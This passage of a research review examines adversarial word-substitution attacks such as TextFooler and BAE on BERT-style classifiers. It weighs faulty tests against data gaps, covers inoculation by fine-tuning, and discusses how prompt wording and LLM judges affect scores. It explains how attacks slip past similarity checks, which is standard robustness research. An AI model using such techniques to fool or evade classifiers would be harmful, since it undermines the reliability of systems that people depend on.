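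Defenders of the data-gap explanation can reply that how much a model relies on frequency depends on its training data. This reliance fell when Lu and colleagues trained classifiers on rare wording, and it grew when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which frequency was a useful clue. This suggests that models learn the reliance from their data and that different data could change it.

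But ordinary text will always contain rare phrases. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one, and many words hardly occur at all. Collecting more text adds examples of each rare phrase, but it also brings in new rare phrases. A model that could handle only phrasings its training data covered well would still have some gap, however much ordinary text its developers collected. Calling that a data gap would be correct for a small classifier trained on a few thousand reviews, but it is much less convincing for a model that was trained on far more text than any person has read and still solves fewer arithmetic problems when they contain unusual words.

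## The case that many of the failures come from faulty tests

Blaming the model or its training data assumes that the model made a mistake. Researchers who blame the test doubt this assumption. Word substitution attacks on small classifiers often change the correct answer. Scoring that marks correct replies as wrong mainly affects large language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

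### Rewrites that change the meaning

Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen TextFooler attacks on BERT. One review calls a film "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT labelled it negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", BERT changed its label to positive, and the attack counted as a success. But "always watchable yet just memorable" is more favourable than the original, and some readers would change their label too. In another review, TextFooler changed "a story powerful enough" to "a story pompous enough", and BERT switched from positive to negative, as a careful reader might.

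To find out how common this is, the researchers showed crowdworkers originals and rewrites side by side and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Morris and colleagues think earlier studies got better ratings partly because they asked how similar the two texts were. People tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. Using an automatic grammar checker, the researchers also found that 38% of the rewrites introduced grammatical errors, as when "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick".

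The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler that used the same search. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9. (They give 0.5 as TextFooler's setting, although the paper that introduced it gives 0.7.) They also required a similarity of 0.98 between the whole original text and its rewrite, and rejected any rewrite in which the checker found a new grammatical error. People now agreed, on average, that the rewrites kept the meaning, but far fewer attacks succeeded.

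| Texts | TextFooler's success rate | Success rate with stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

BERT failed mostly when the attack could use words that were only loosely related to the originals. When the researchers dropped only the limit on word similarity, the attack's success rate rose to between 53% and 87%. When they dropped only the grammar check, it rose by less than two percentage points, so bad grammar was not the main reason for the earlier success.

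A strict limit also rejects some valid rewrites, so the drop in success doesn't measure how many of TextFooler's rewrites were invalid. The stricter attack still succeeded on 5% to 15% of texts, with rewrites that people generally accepted, so some of BERT's failures are real.

### An estimate of how many attacks keep the meaning

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made the strongest version of this criticism in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE) against BERT on Yelp reviews and on AG News, a set of news articles to be sorted into four topics. They then showed crowdworkers 100 substitutions from each attack, with a few words of context on either side. The workers rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

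Hauser and colleagues counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions passed, and it did best of the four. But an attack usually changes several words, and the researchers counted a whole rewrite as valid only if every substitution in it was. If q is the share of valid substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, the share of valid attacks is approximately

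p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a rewrite with one substitution is valid 24% of the time, one with two substitutions 0.24² or 5.8% of the time, and one with three 0.24³ or 1.4% of the time. Nearly all the valid rewrites therefore changed only one or two words. Averaged over the numbers of substitutions that occurred, the estimated share of valid rewrites is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which gives the headline finding that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

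Multiplying in this way assumes that each substitution's validity is independent of the others'. Hauser and colleagues accept that this is false, but argue that their estimate probably still overstates the share of valid attacks, mainly because a reader who sees several changes together is less likely to accept them all. That is plausible, though they did not test it. But valid substitutions probably also cluster, because some texts have more words with good synonyms than others, and this would make the estimate too low. If 44% of substitutions are valid in half of the texts and 4% in the other half, the average is still 24%, but 4.3% of rewrites with three substitutions are valid, three times as many as the formula gives. Even with perfect clustering, no more than 24% of such rewrites could be valid, so most attacks would still fail this standard.

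The standard is a bigger problem because it requires each substitution to keep the meaning, while an adversarial example only needs to keep the correct answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the same four attacks on a different set of reviews by asking people to label the rewrites, and many passed that would fail the stricter standard.

| Attack | Substitutions that keep the meaning | Estimated share of attacks that keep the meaning | Rewrites to which people gave the expected label |
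|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly under 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |

The figure for unaltered reviews was 88.8%, so TextFooler's rewrites were nearly as easy to label as ordinary text. The case for a faulty test is strong for BAE, where people were close to guessing, and weak for TextFooler, at least for reviews. A long review can keep the same correct label despite a bad substitution, as the one with "neatest" in place of "dullest" did, but fewer NLI pairs would.

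### The defence, and two readings of it

Hauser and colleagues also tried to protect BERT. During training, they replaced the words that mattered most to each prediction, up to 40% of the text, with random neighbours in the word vectors that TextFooler uses. They trained BERT on both the original and the altered text, with the same label. To classify a new text, a program makes eight copies, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, adds up BERT's outputs for the copies and chooses the label with the highest total.

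| | AG News, ordinary accuracy | AG News, TextFooler's success | Yelp, ordinary accuracy | Yelp, TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Training on random substitutions | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| The same, plus eight altered copies | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

The researchers conclude that the attacks succeed by producing text outside the training distribution. The extra training prevented about two-thirds of TextFooler's attacks on Yelp, which supports this explanation. But it fits awkwardly with their other claim, that most of the substitutions change the text's meaning. If they do, the training also taught BERT to keep its old label for texts that now mean something else. That would make BERT harder to attack without making it more accurate. The researchers themselves call it debatable whether a text with 40% of its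 words replaced is still a valid input.

Morris and colleagues' own training experiment slightly supports this worry. When they added 7,382 of TextFooler's rewrites to BERT's training data, its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell a little. Adding 825 rewrites from the stricter attack raised accuracy a little, as we would expect if fewer of those rewrites had the wrong label. Neither set made BERT noticeably harder to attack.

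The second step's near-total success is also less certain than it looks, because Hauser and colleagues applied it to rewrites that an attack had already found and didn't let the attack search against the complete system. They expect such a search to remain difficult, because an attacker would learn less from each answer.

Hiding 5% of the words at random restored the right label for about 60% of the successful attacks, so the wordings that fool BERT seem to be isolated among many harmless ones. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports the same pattern. A search found a failing combination of substitutions for 89.9% of IMDb reviews, but on a set of shorter reviews, BERT withstood random substitutions more than 90% of the time for 91% of the texts. Contrary to Hauser and colleagues, the paper concludes that these failures are ordinary errors of generalisation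 on text that does belong to the distribution.

Judging by word counts, faulty tests and gaps in the training data may each explain some of the failures. In AG News, the words TextFooler removed had a median count of 736 in the training data and their replacements a median of 18, which matches the preference for rare words that other researchers found. BERT-Attack's replacements were much more common, with a median of 344 compared with 585 for the originals, yet it still succeeded on 79% of articles. Hauser and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT-Attack has the weakest checks on meaning. An attack that must stay close to the original meaning has to rely on words that are rare in the training data, while one with weaker checks can use common words that mean something else. If so, a stricter check on meaning would remove some faulty tests, and data gaps would account for a larger share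 of the remaining failures.

### Why automatic checks let bad substitutions through

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines where the bad substitutions come from. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which lists them separately for each sense of a word. In the film review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym. When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the word means something closer to "urge" or "advocate". PWWS puts the synonyms for all senses into one list, so it may change the review to "I highly urge it".

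In 4,140 successful attacks on a news classifier, PWWS swapped 26,600 words. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms for the right sense of the word, while 75% were for a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense. Attacks that don't use a thesaurus choose from even worse candidates. Of the 30 nearest neighbours in the word vectors that TextFooler uses, on average only 0.22 were WordNet synonyms for the right sense and 1.01 for a wrong one. BERT's top 30 predictions for a hidden word contained an average of 0.08 synonyms for the right sense.

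The attacks rely on automatic checks to remove the bad candidates, but these checks work poorly:

- **Word similarity** separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly. But it is only slightly better than chance at separating synonyms for the right sense from synonyms for a wrong one.
- **Sentence similarity** barely distinguishes any of them. Replacing words with their antonyms lowered the score by about as much as replacing them with synonyms.
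- **The grammar checker** that Morris and colleagues used misses most wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, and the checker reported 0.97 errors.

The last result also affects the stricter version of TextFooler. That version often changed only a verb's ending, because forms of the same verb have very similar word vectors and the grammar checker did not flag the changes. The reported rate of zero grammatical errors therefore means only that the checker found none.

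Hauser and colleagues found another weakness in how TextFooler applies its sentence check. After each substitution, the program compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original. Each change can be small enough to pass while the text drifts far from the original. When the researchers compared each version with the original, at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

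Chiang and Lee call wrong-sense synonyms and wrong verb forms invalid, which is again a stricter standard than requiring the correct answer to stay the same. An article about share prices is still business news if "recommend" becomes "urge", and a reader can easily label a review with a wrong verb ending. They also used a program to identify each word's sense and WordNet to list the synonyms, and asked no people to judge the thousands of other candidates. Their figures explain well why so many rewrites read badly, but are weaker evidence of how many have a different correct answer. However, *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks using human judges and found that most did not properly preserve the original label.

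When an attack records a failure, the mistake may be the similarity model's in approving the rewrite, rather than the classifier's. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an NLI example whose premise describes two bearded men sitting side by side. When the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down", the classifier changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. The new answer was correct, but the similarity model had scored the two hypotheses as close enough, so an attack would have recorded a failure.

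To compare the two kinds of mistake, Morris ran one search for synonyms that fooled classifiers and another for antonyms that fooled similarity models. At any threshold, the first search succeeded more than twice as often as the second. He takes this as a sign that most recorded failures are the classifier's mistakes. The result is only indirect evidence against the strongest version of the faulty-test argument, because he deliberately looked for bad rewrites in the antonym search, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary attack produces them.

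### What remains after people filter the rewrites

The most direct approach is to have people remove the faulty examples and then see whether models still fail. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this in *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), which introduced the AdvGLUE benchmark. They attacked fine-tuned models on five tasks and kept only the altered examples that passed four filters. Each example had to fool two other models as well as the one it was made for, and could change no more than 15% of the words. At least four of five trained annotators had to agree on its label, and that label had to match the original's.

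The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the adversarial examples changed the meaning or misled annotators. The detailed figures don't support this, because most of the rewrites never reached an annotator. For the five word-level attacks, the average results on two of the tasks were:

| What happened to the rewrites | Film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool the other models | 62% | 41% |
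| Changed too many words | 16% | 39% |
| Annotators disagreed about the label | 8% | 9% |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 4% | 5% |
| Kept | 10% | 6% |

Annotators saw about 22% of the film-review rewrites. Of those, they agreed on a different label for 18%, confirmed the original label for 46%, and failed to agree on 36%. Across all five tasks, they changed the label of 18% to 31% of the rewrites they saw and did not reach the required agreement on another 32% to 52%.

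Some of that disagreement would occur on ordinary text. On unaltered MNLI pairs, a single annotator was right about 80% of the time. If annotators made mistakes independently, at least four out of five would be right on only about 75% of ordinary pairs, and the other quarter would fail the same filter. About 9% of ordinary film reviews would also fail. After the attacks, 45% of the MNLI rewrites and 36% of the film reviews lacked agreement, so the attacks clearly made the texts harder to label.

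Models still did very badly on the rewrites that passed the filters. ELECTRA's average score fell from 93.2 on the ordinary tasks to 41.7 on AdvGLUE, and the best model, DeBERTa, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. Faulty labels can't explain such a large gap, since single annotators matched the majority label on 85% to 92% of the filtered rewrites, depending on the task. However, the scores exaggerate how fragile the models are, because every automatic rewrite in the set had already fooled three models. Attacks succeeded on 63% of the film reviews before filtering, but only 6.5% of the reviews yielded a rewrite that passed all four filters.

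### Correct replies marked as wrong

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so scoring it is simple. A large language model answers in its own words, and a program has to decide whether they match the reference answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording arises at this step. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", its F1 score, which is based on shared words, is only 0.5. New instructions can therefore change a model's score just by leading it to phrase the same answer differently.

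They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. GPT-4o had paraphrased most of the templates from an original. One multiple-choice template labels the options A to D and includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option", followed by the choice. Another numbers them 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:". They scored the answers in the usual way and then again with an LLM judge, a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and checks whether the reply matches the reference.

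For multiple-choice questions, the usual method was log-likelihood scoring. A program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options as the next piece of text and takes the most probable as its choice, so the model never writes an answer. This can go wrong if the template makes other words more likely to come first. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among four options would score 25%, and it is hard to believe that a model that reaches 90% on the same questions can do no better than that. With the LLM judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of only 0.005.

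The choice of template also affected which model scored highest. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under two templates and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
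| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column gives the fair comparison, because adding three stronger models makes the order easier to reproduce. The instability almost disappears on ARC-Challenge, but a good deal of it remains on GPQA.

Two further results support Hua and colleagues. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the usual scoring already used software that recognises equivalent formulas, and rankings were as stable with it as with the LLM judge, so careful rules can work as well as a judge. Results for an older model, Llama-2-7B, also became more stable, with the standard deviation falling from 0.14 to 0.02, so the greater stability can't be due only to better models.

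### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check the LLM judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The students' majority verdict agreed closely with the judge's on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, which asks about stories and film scripts. But the students' verdicts also varied with the template, staying the same under all twelve for 73% of the questions, with a range from 88% on short factual questions to 52% on GPQA. The 73% includes questions the model got wrong all twelve times.

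A new template can change a model's individual answers without changing its average accuracy, for example by making it wrong on five questions it used to get right and right on five others. Someone comparing models can ignore this, but a user who asks one of the first five questions gets a wrong answer. The models always chose their most probable words in these tests, so random word choice did not cause the changes. On the mathematics problems, however, the templates also came with different worked examples, so wording wasn't the only thing that varied.

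The 27% rate of mixed verdicts also sounds worse than it is. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each question correctly under each of twelve templates, it would still fail at least once on about 31% of the questions. The model's answers depended more heavily on the template on GPQA, where nearly half the questions had mixed verdicts.

When a language model judge replaces the scoring rule, the judge's own sensitivity to wording also matters. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this sensitivity for 25 judges in *JudgeSense*. They gave each judge the same item under two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by enough to matter in practice on two. The effect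 on ratings of a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 was roughly three times the next largest.

This weakens Hua and colleagues' argument only a little. Their judge was given the reference answer and only had to check whether the reply matched it, which is much easier than rating coherence. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge. An earlier version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark is a good example of a faulty test. They withdrew it partly because one of its "equivalent" instructions had swapped the meanings of the two answers, which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

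A more important limit is that Hua and colleagues reworded only the instructions around each question, so their results don't show how models respond to a reworded question. The eight-point drop in *Adam's Law* came from rewording the problems themselves. The answer to a school mathematics problem is a single number, so a correct reply is unlikely to be marked wrong. Scoring errors could explain that drop only if they were much more common in replies to the rarer wording.

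## Whether a little more training removes the failure

Liu and colleagues fine-tune a model on a small dose of the examples it fails on, to tell whether the cause is a gap in the training data or a weakness in the model. They call this test inoculation by fine-tuning. Geiger and colleagues proved that the training data were sufficient for their artificial sentences, but nobody can prove that for ordinary English, where inoculation is the most direct test of this kind.

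The test has four steps:

1. Split a challenge set into a small training portion and a test portion.
2. Train a model on an original dataset, such as MNLI, and measure its score on the original test set and on the challenge test portion. The difference is the performance gap.
3. Continue training the model on some of the challenge examples. Stop when its score on held-out original examples has not improved for five passes through the data.
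4. Measure both scores again, then repeat with more challenge examples, up to 1,000.

If S₀ is the original test score before the extra training, and C₀ and C₁ are the challenge scores before and after it, the share of the gap that closes is

(C₁ − C₀) / (S₀ − C₀).

A model that scores 80% on the original test and 60% on the challenge set, and then rises to 78% on the challenge set, has closed 90% of the gap. Liu and colleagues distinguish three results:

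| Challenge score | Original score | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original data lacked variety (a data gap) |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model can't adapt to this kind of text (a model weakness) |
| May rise or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because their answers occur in different proportions |

### Results on six challenge sets

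Liu and colleagues studied six challenge sets. Five contain altered NLI pairs, and on these they tested two models older than BERT, ESIM and the decomposable attention model. The sixth is Adversarial SQuAD, on which they tested two question-answering models, BiDAF and QANet.

| Challenge set | What it contains | Gap after extra training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% with 100 examples | Stays high |
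| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% with 100 examples | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words, such as "ordets" | Most of it remains | Stays the same |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | Most of it remains | Stays the same |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs about quantities | Closes fully, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for decomposable attention | Falls substantially |
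| Adversarial SQuAD | A distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph | BiDAF closes over 60% with 400 examples | Falls by 7% |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set. Liu and colleagues conclude that models fail on the word overlap and negation sets because of a gap in MNLI that is easy to fill. But every altered hypothesis in a set ends with the same phrase, such as "and true is true", so a model could improve on the set just by learning to ignore that phrase. It might then be no better on HANS, which tests hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but mean something different.

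Liu and colleagues trained a version of ESIM that read each word letter by letter as well as whole, because a model that knows only whole words can get little information from a misspelling like "ordets". This version also failed to adapt to spelling errors, so they think the weakness goes beyond how the models represent words. The length result matters less, because ESIM's gap there was only 2.5 points to begin with.

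### When a closed gap reflects a quirk of the test

ESIM's success on numerical reasoning looks suspicious, because a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't need to. Three rules, which take no account of the numbers, give the right answer for 82% of the set:

| Rule, applied in this order | Pairs it covers | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---|---|
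| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Otherwise, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 |

Random guessing would get a third of them right. The rules may also explain why the models got worse at MNLI, where "more than" in a hypothesis is no reason to answer "neutral".

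Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, made this into a general objection. A model that does well after inoculation may have learned the skill or only the particular challenge set, and testing it on other examples from the same set doesn't show which. They wrote numerical pairs in which "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years" entails that it lasted more than 2 years, contradicts that it lasted less than 5, and leaves open whether it lasted 8. When they trained BERT on one range of numbers and tested it on another, what it had learned did not transfer, although anyone who understands "more than" can apply it to numbers of any size. BERT could also learn that "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him" mean the same, but only from a fairly wide variety of complex sentences.

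In Adversarial SQuAD, the distracting sentence always comes last, and Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF seemed to exploit this. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, checked how much of the improvement depends on that position. They inoculated a small ELECTRA model, then tested it on a version of Adversarial SQuAD with each paragraph's sentences in random order and on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions. They used one group of training examples chosen at random and another made up of the examples on which the model's score had varied most during an earlier round of training.

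| F1 score | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | The same, sentences shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before inoculation | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| After 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| After 500 selected examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

With random examples, the model gained 10.3 points on the usual version and 4.9 on the shuffled one, so roughly half of the improvement depended on the position of the distracting sentence. Both gains may be too high, because Chen and Tanrikulu don't mention keeping the training questions out of the test. Inoculation also made the model slightly worse at TriviaQA, so it doesn't seem to have improved reading comprehension in general.

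### Whether the repair carries over to other constructions

Training on one construction and testing on another avoids much of this problem, and Min and colleagues did this with BERT and HANS. If their missed connection hypothesis about BERT's failures is right, a few examples of one construction should also improve performance on others. If their representational inadequacy hypothesis is right, BERT would need many examples of each construction, and little would carry over to the others.

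The researchers took sentences from MNLI and swapped their subjects and objects. For example, they changed "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" to "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the second sentence as not following from the first. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's training data and fine-tuned BERT on the mixture, 15 times for each size. Unlike inoculation, this uses no examples from the challenge set.

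Training on the largest set raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on the HANS pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On HANS's own swapped sentences, its accuracy rose from 19% to 100% after 405 examples. It also improved on constructions that the swaps were not designed to teach, such as relative clauses, from 33% to 83%.

BERT improved partly because training on hundreds of pairs with the answer "doesn't follow" made it give that answer more often, including when it was wrong. Averaging its accuracy on the two kinds of pair corrects for this, since a model that always gives the same answer averages 0.50.

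| Construction | Hypothesis doesn't follow | Hypothesis follows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clauses | 0.33 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.66 → 0.86 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.41 → 0.89 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.88 |
| Conjunctions | 0.45 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Passives | 0.01 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 0.67 | 0.51 → 0.40 |

The first three averages rise clearly, which supports the missed connection hypothesis. On passives, BERT ended up worse than guessing. It may have learned from the swaps that reversing the order of the nouns makes a hypothesis false. That rule fails for passives, because "The senators were helped by the managers" entails "The managers helped the senators", which reverses the nouns, but not "The senators helped the managers".

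BERT can't have learned only a rule about noun order, though. It also became much better at pairs like "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second even though the banker comes before the tourists in both. BERT seems to have already learned enough about relative clauses to start using that information, but not enough about passives to treat them as an exception.

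Training on passive sentences didn't help either. After training on 1,215 passive pairs, BERT was right on only 1% of the passive test pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Min and colleagues therefore think that representational inadequacy may explain the failure on passives, and that BERT would need many more examples to learn them. They didn't try a larger set, so this conclusion is less secure. The swaps also did little for the subsequence heuristic, where the same average rose only from 0.52 to 0.54.

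### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) compared five kinds of edit to the hypotheses in a version of NLI where the premise is a table of facts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 500 examples of one kind and tested it on all five.

| Extra training | Typing errors | Negation | Numbers | Places | Paraphrases | Unaltered |
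|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% | 67.1% | 72.7% |
| Typing errors | 59.2% | 43.7% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| Negation | 52.8% | 71.9% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 66.9% |
| Numbers | 47.3% | 49.6% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 62.1% |
| Places | 47.4% | 53.9% | 84.6% | 86.1% | 53.5% | 55.8% |
| Paraphrases | 58.3% | 40.8% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 66.8% | 73.6% |

Training on edited numbers helped with edited places and vice versa, but the two kinds of edit are very similar. In the researchers' published examples, both replace a correct detail with a wrong one, such as "over 5 years" with "over 10 years". The same training made RoBERTa worse on statements with typing errors, paraphrases and unaltered statements.

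Training on paraphrases barely changed accuracy on either paraphrases or unaltered statements. By Liu and colleagues' interpretation, that is a model weakness. However, the accuracy gap between the two was under 6 points before training. Automatic tools also helped produce the altered statements, so some paraphrases may have changed the correct answer. Training can't close a gap that comes from random errors in the answer key.

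Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how training on one kind of edit can do harm. Suppose the premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The training examples change "eating" to "drinking", which changes the correct answer. A model can get all of these right by using only the verbs, and it will then miss the difference when "two children" becomes "three children".

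Joshi and He tested this on RoBERTa with 1,400 training examples at a time. Training on edits that insert words gave 79.3% accuracy on new insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on ordinary examples. But on edits involving negation, the same training gave 55.0%, compared with 69.3%. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that training on edits does worse than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal. When they mixed more kinds of edit into the same number of examples, accuracy on a different NLI dataset rose. These edits change the correct answer, so they address overstability, but variety probably helps with paraphrases as well.

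### From the result to the cause

Even when a gap closes because the model has learned the skill, this shows only that the model's family can learn it. Liu and colleagues define a model weakness as an inability of a whole family of models, so a closed gap rules out a weakness in that sense. A model already trained on MNLI and in use still fails, and it doesn't help its users that a few hundred more examples would have prevented this.

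How far the failure can be attributed to the data also depends on how many examples a good learner should need. MNLI already contained 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap shortcut, and BERT mostly learned the shortcut anyway. Adding another 405 pairs changed its behaviour. The failure is a data gap if 261 pairs were too few, but a model weakness if a better learner would have managed with them. Min and colleagues show that better data can repair much of the failure, but say that a model with a strong built-in tendency to use grammar would ultimately be preferable.

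A gap that remains after extra training is even harder to interpret, because the training can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities. The decomposable attention model needed 750 numerical examples where ESIM needed 100, so researchers who stopped at 100 might have concluded that the model had a weakness. The result can also depend on the training settings. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) inoculated RoBERTa on the same kind of table task. They tried three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model, and training did not converge with two of them.

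The researchers' main result shows that a drop in the original score is easy to misread. They edited hypotheses about tables and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 of the edited pairs. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% on edited pairs whose correct answer had changed, but fell from 74.9% to 67.4% on the standard test. They conclude that the field needs better models or better training.

But they had edited only entailments and contradictions, so "neutral" was never the answer in the extra training. On a sample of unedited entailments and contradictions, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%. Most of the loss on the standard test therefore probably came from neutral pairs, which RoBERTa had stopped recognising. Liu and colleagues warn that inoculation is not very informative when most of the challenge examples have the same answer, and the same seems to apply when one answer is missing.

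### Training large language models for consistency

Researchers now use much the same idea as a remedy for large language models, training them on several wordings of each question. The target answer can be the known correct one or, as in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025), one from a more consistent model, GPT-4. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses no target answer and instead rewards a model when its replies to different paraphrases resemble each other. Without a separate reward for accuracy, a model could get the highest reward by making the same mistake every time.

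Any such method needs to be compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which can have a large effect by itself. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports that altered prompts lowered the scores of untuned programming models by an average of 78.2%. Fine-tuning on altered prompts reduced that drop to 8.2%, but fine-tuning on ordinary prompts achieved most of the same improvement, reducing it to 12.8%.

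In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate each multiple-choice question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stayed the same. The test used three wordings of every question: the original, one by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings, averaged over all questions, so lower is better.

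| Model | Spread, general knowledge | Accuracy, general knowledge | Spread, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 → 0.16 | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.26 → 0.20 | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.16 → 0.14 | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.15 → 0.16 | 34.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.14 → 0.13 | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.04 → 0.03 | 94.2% → 95.1% |

Llama improved the most, but the comparison favours it because Choi included only questions on which Llama had been fully reliable under one or two of the three wordings. Almost any change to Llama would make it look more consistent on questions chosen that way. The other two models, which were not used to select the questions, changed much less. Gemini and Claude also wrote the paraphrases in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to other kinds of rewording.

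*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on that point. Its method asks a model the same question in several prompt formats, then trains the model to give the majority answer under every format, without using any correct answers. On eleven datasets, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's agreement across formats rose by 11.6 percentage points, and its average F1 rose by 8.9 points. Both measures also improved when the researchers trained the model on five formats and tested it on five others. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations.

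The method works only as well as the majority answer. On a task that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the Qwen model started with an F1 of only 11.5. Training made its answers slightly more consistent, raising agreement from 85% to 87%, but lowered its F1 to 10.0. Hejabi and colleagues didn't test adversarial edits, but they describe an earlier method, CoIN, which trains a model on paraphrased instructions. In tests with typing errors, swapped words and other changes, the model's accuracy was 2.5% higher on average than with ordinary instruction training.

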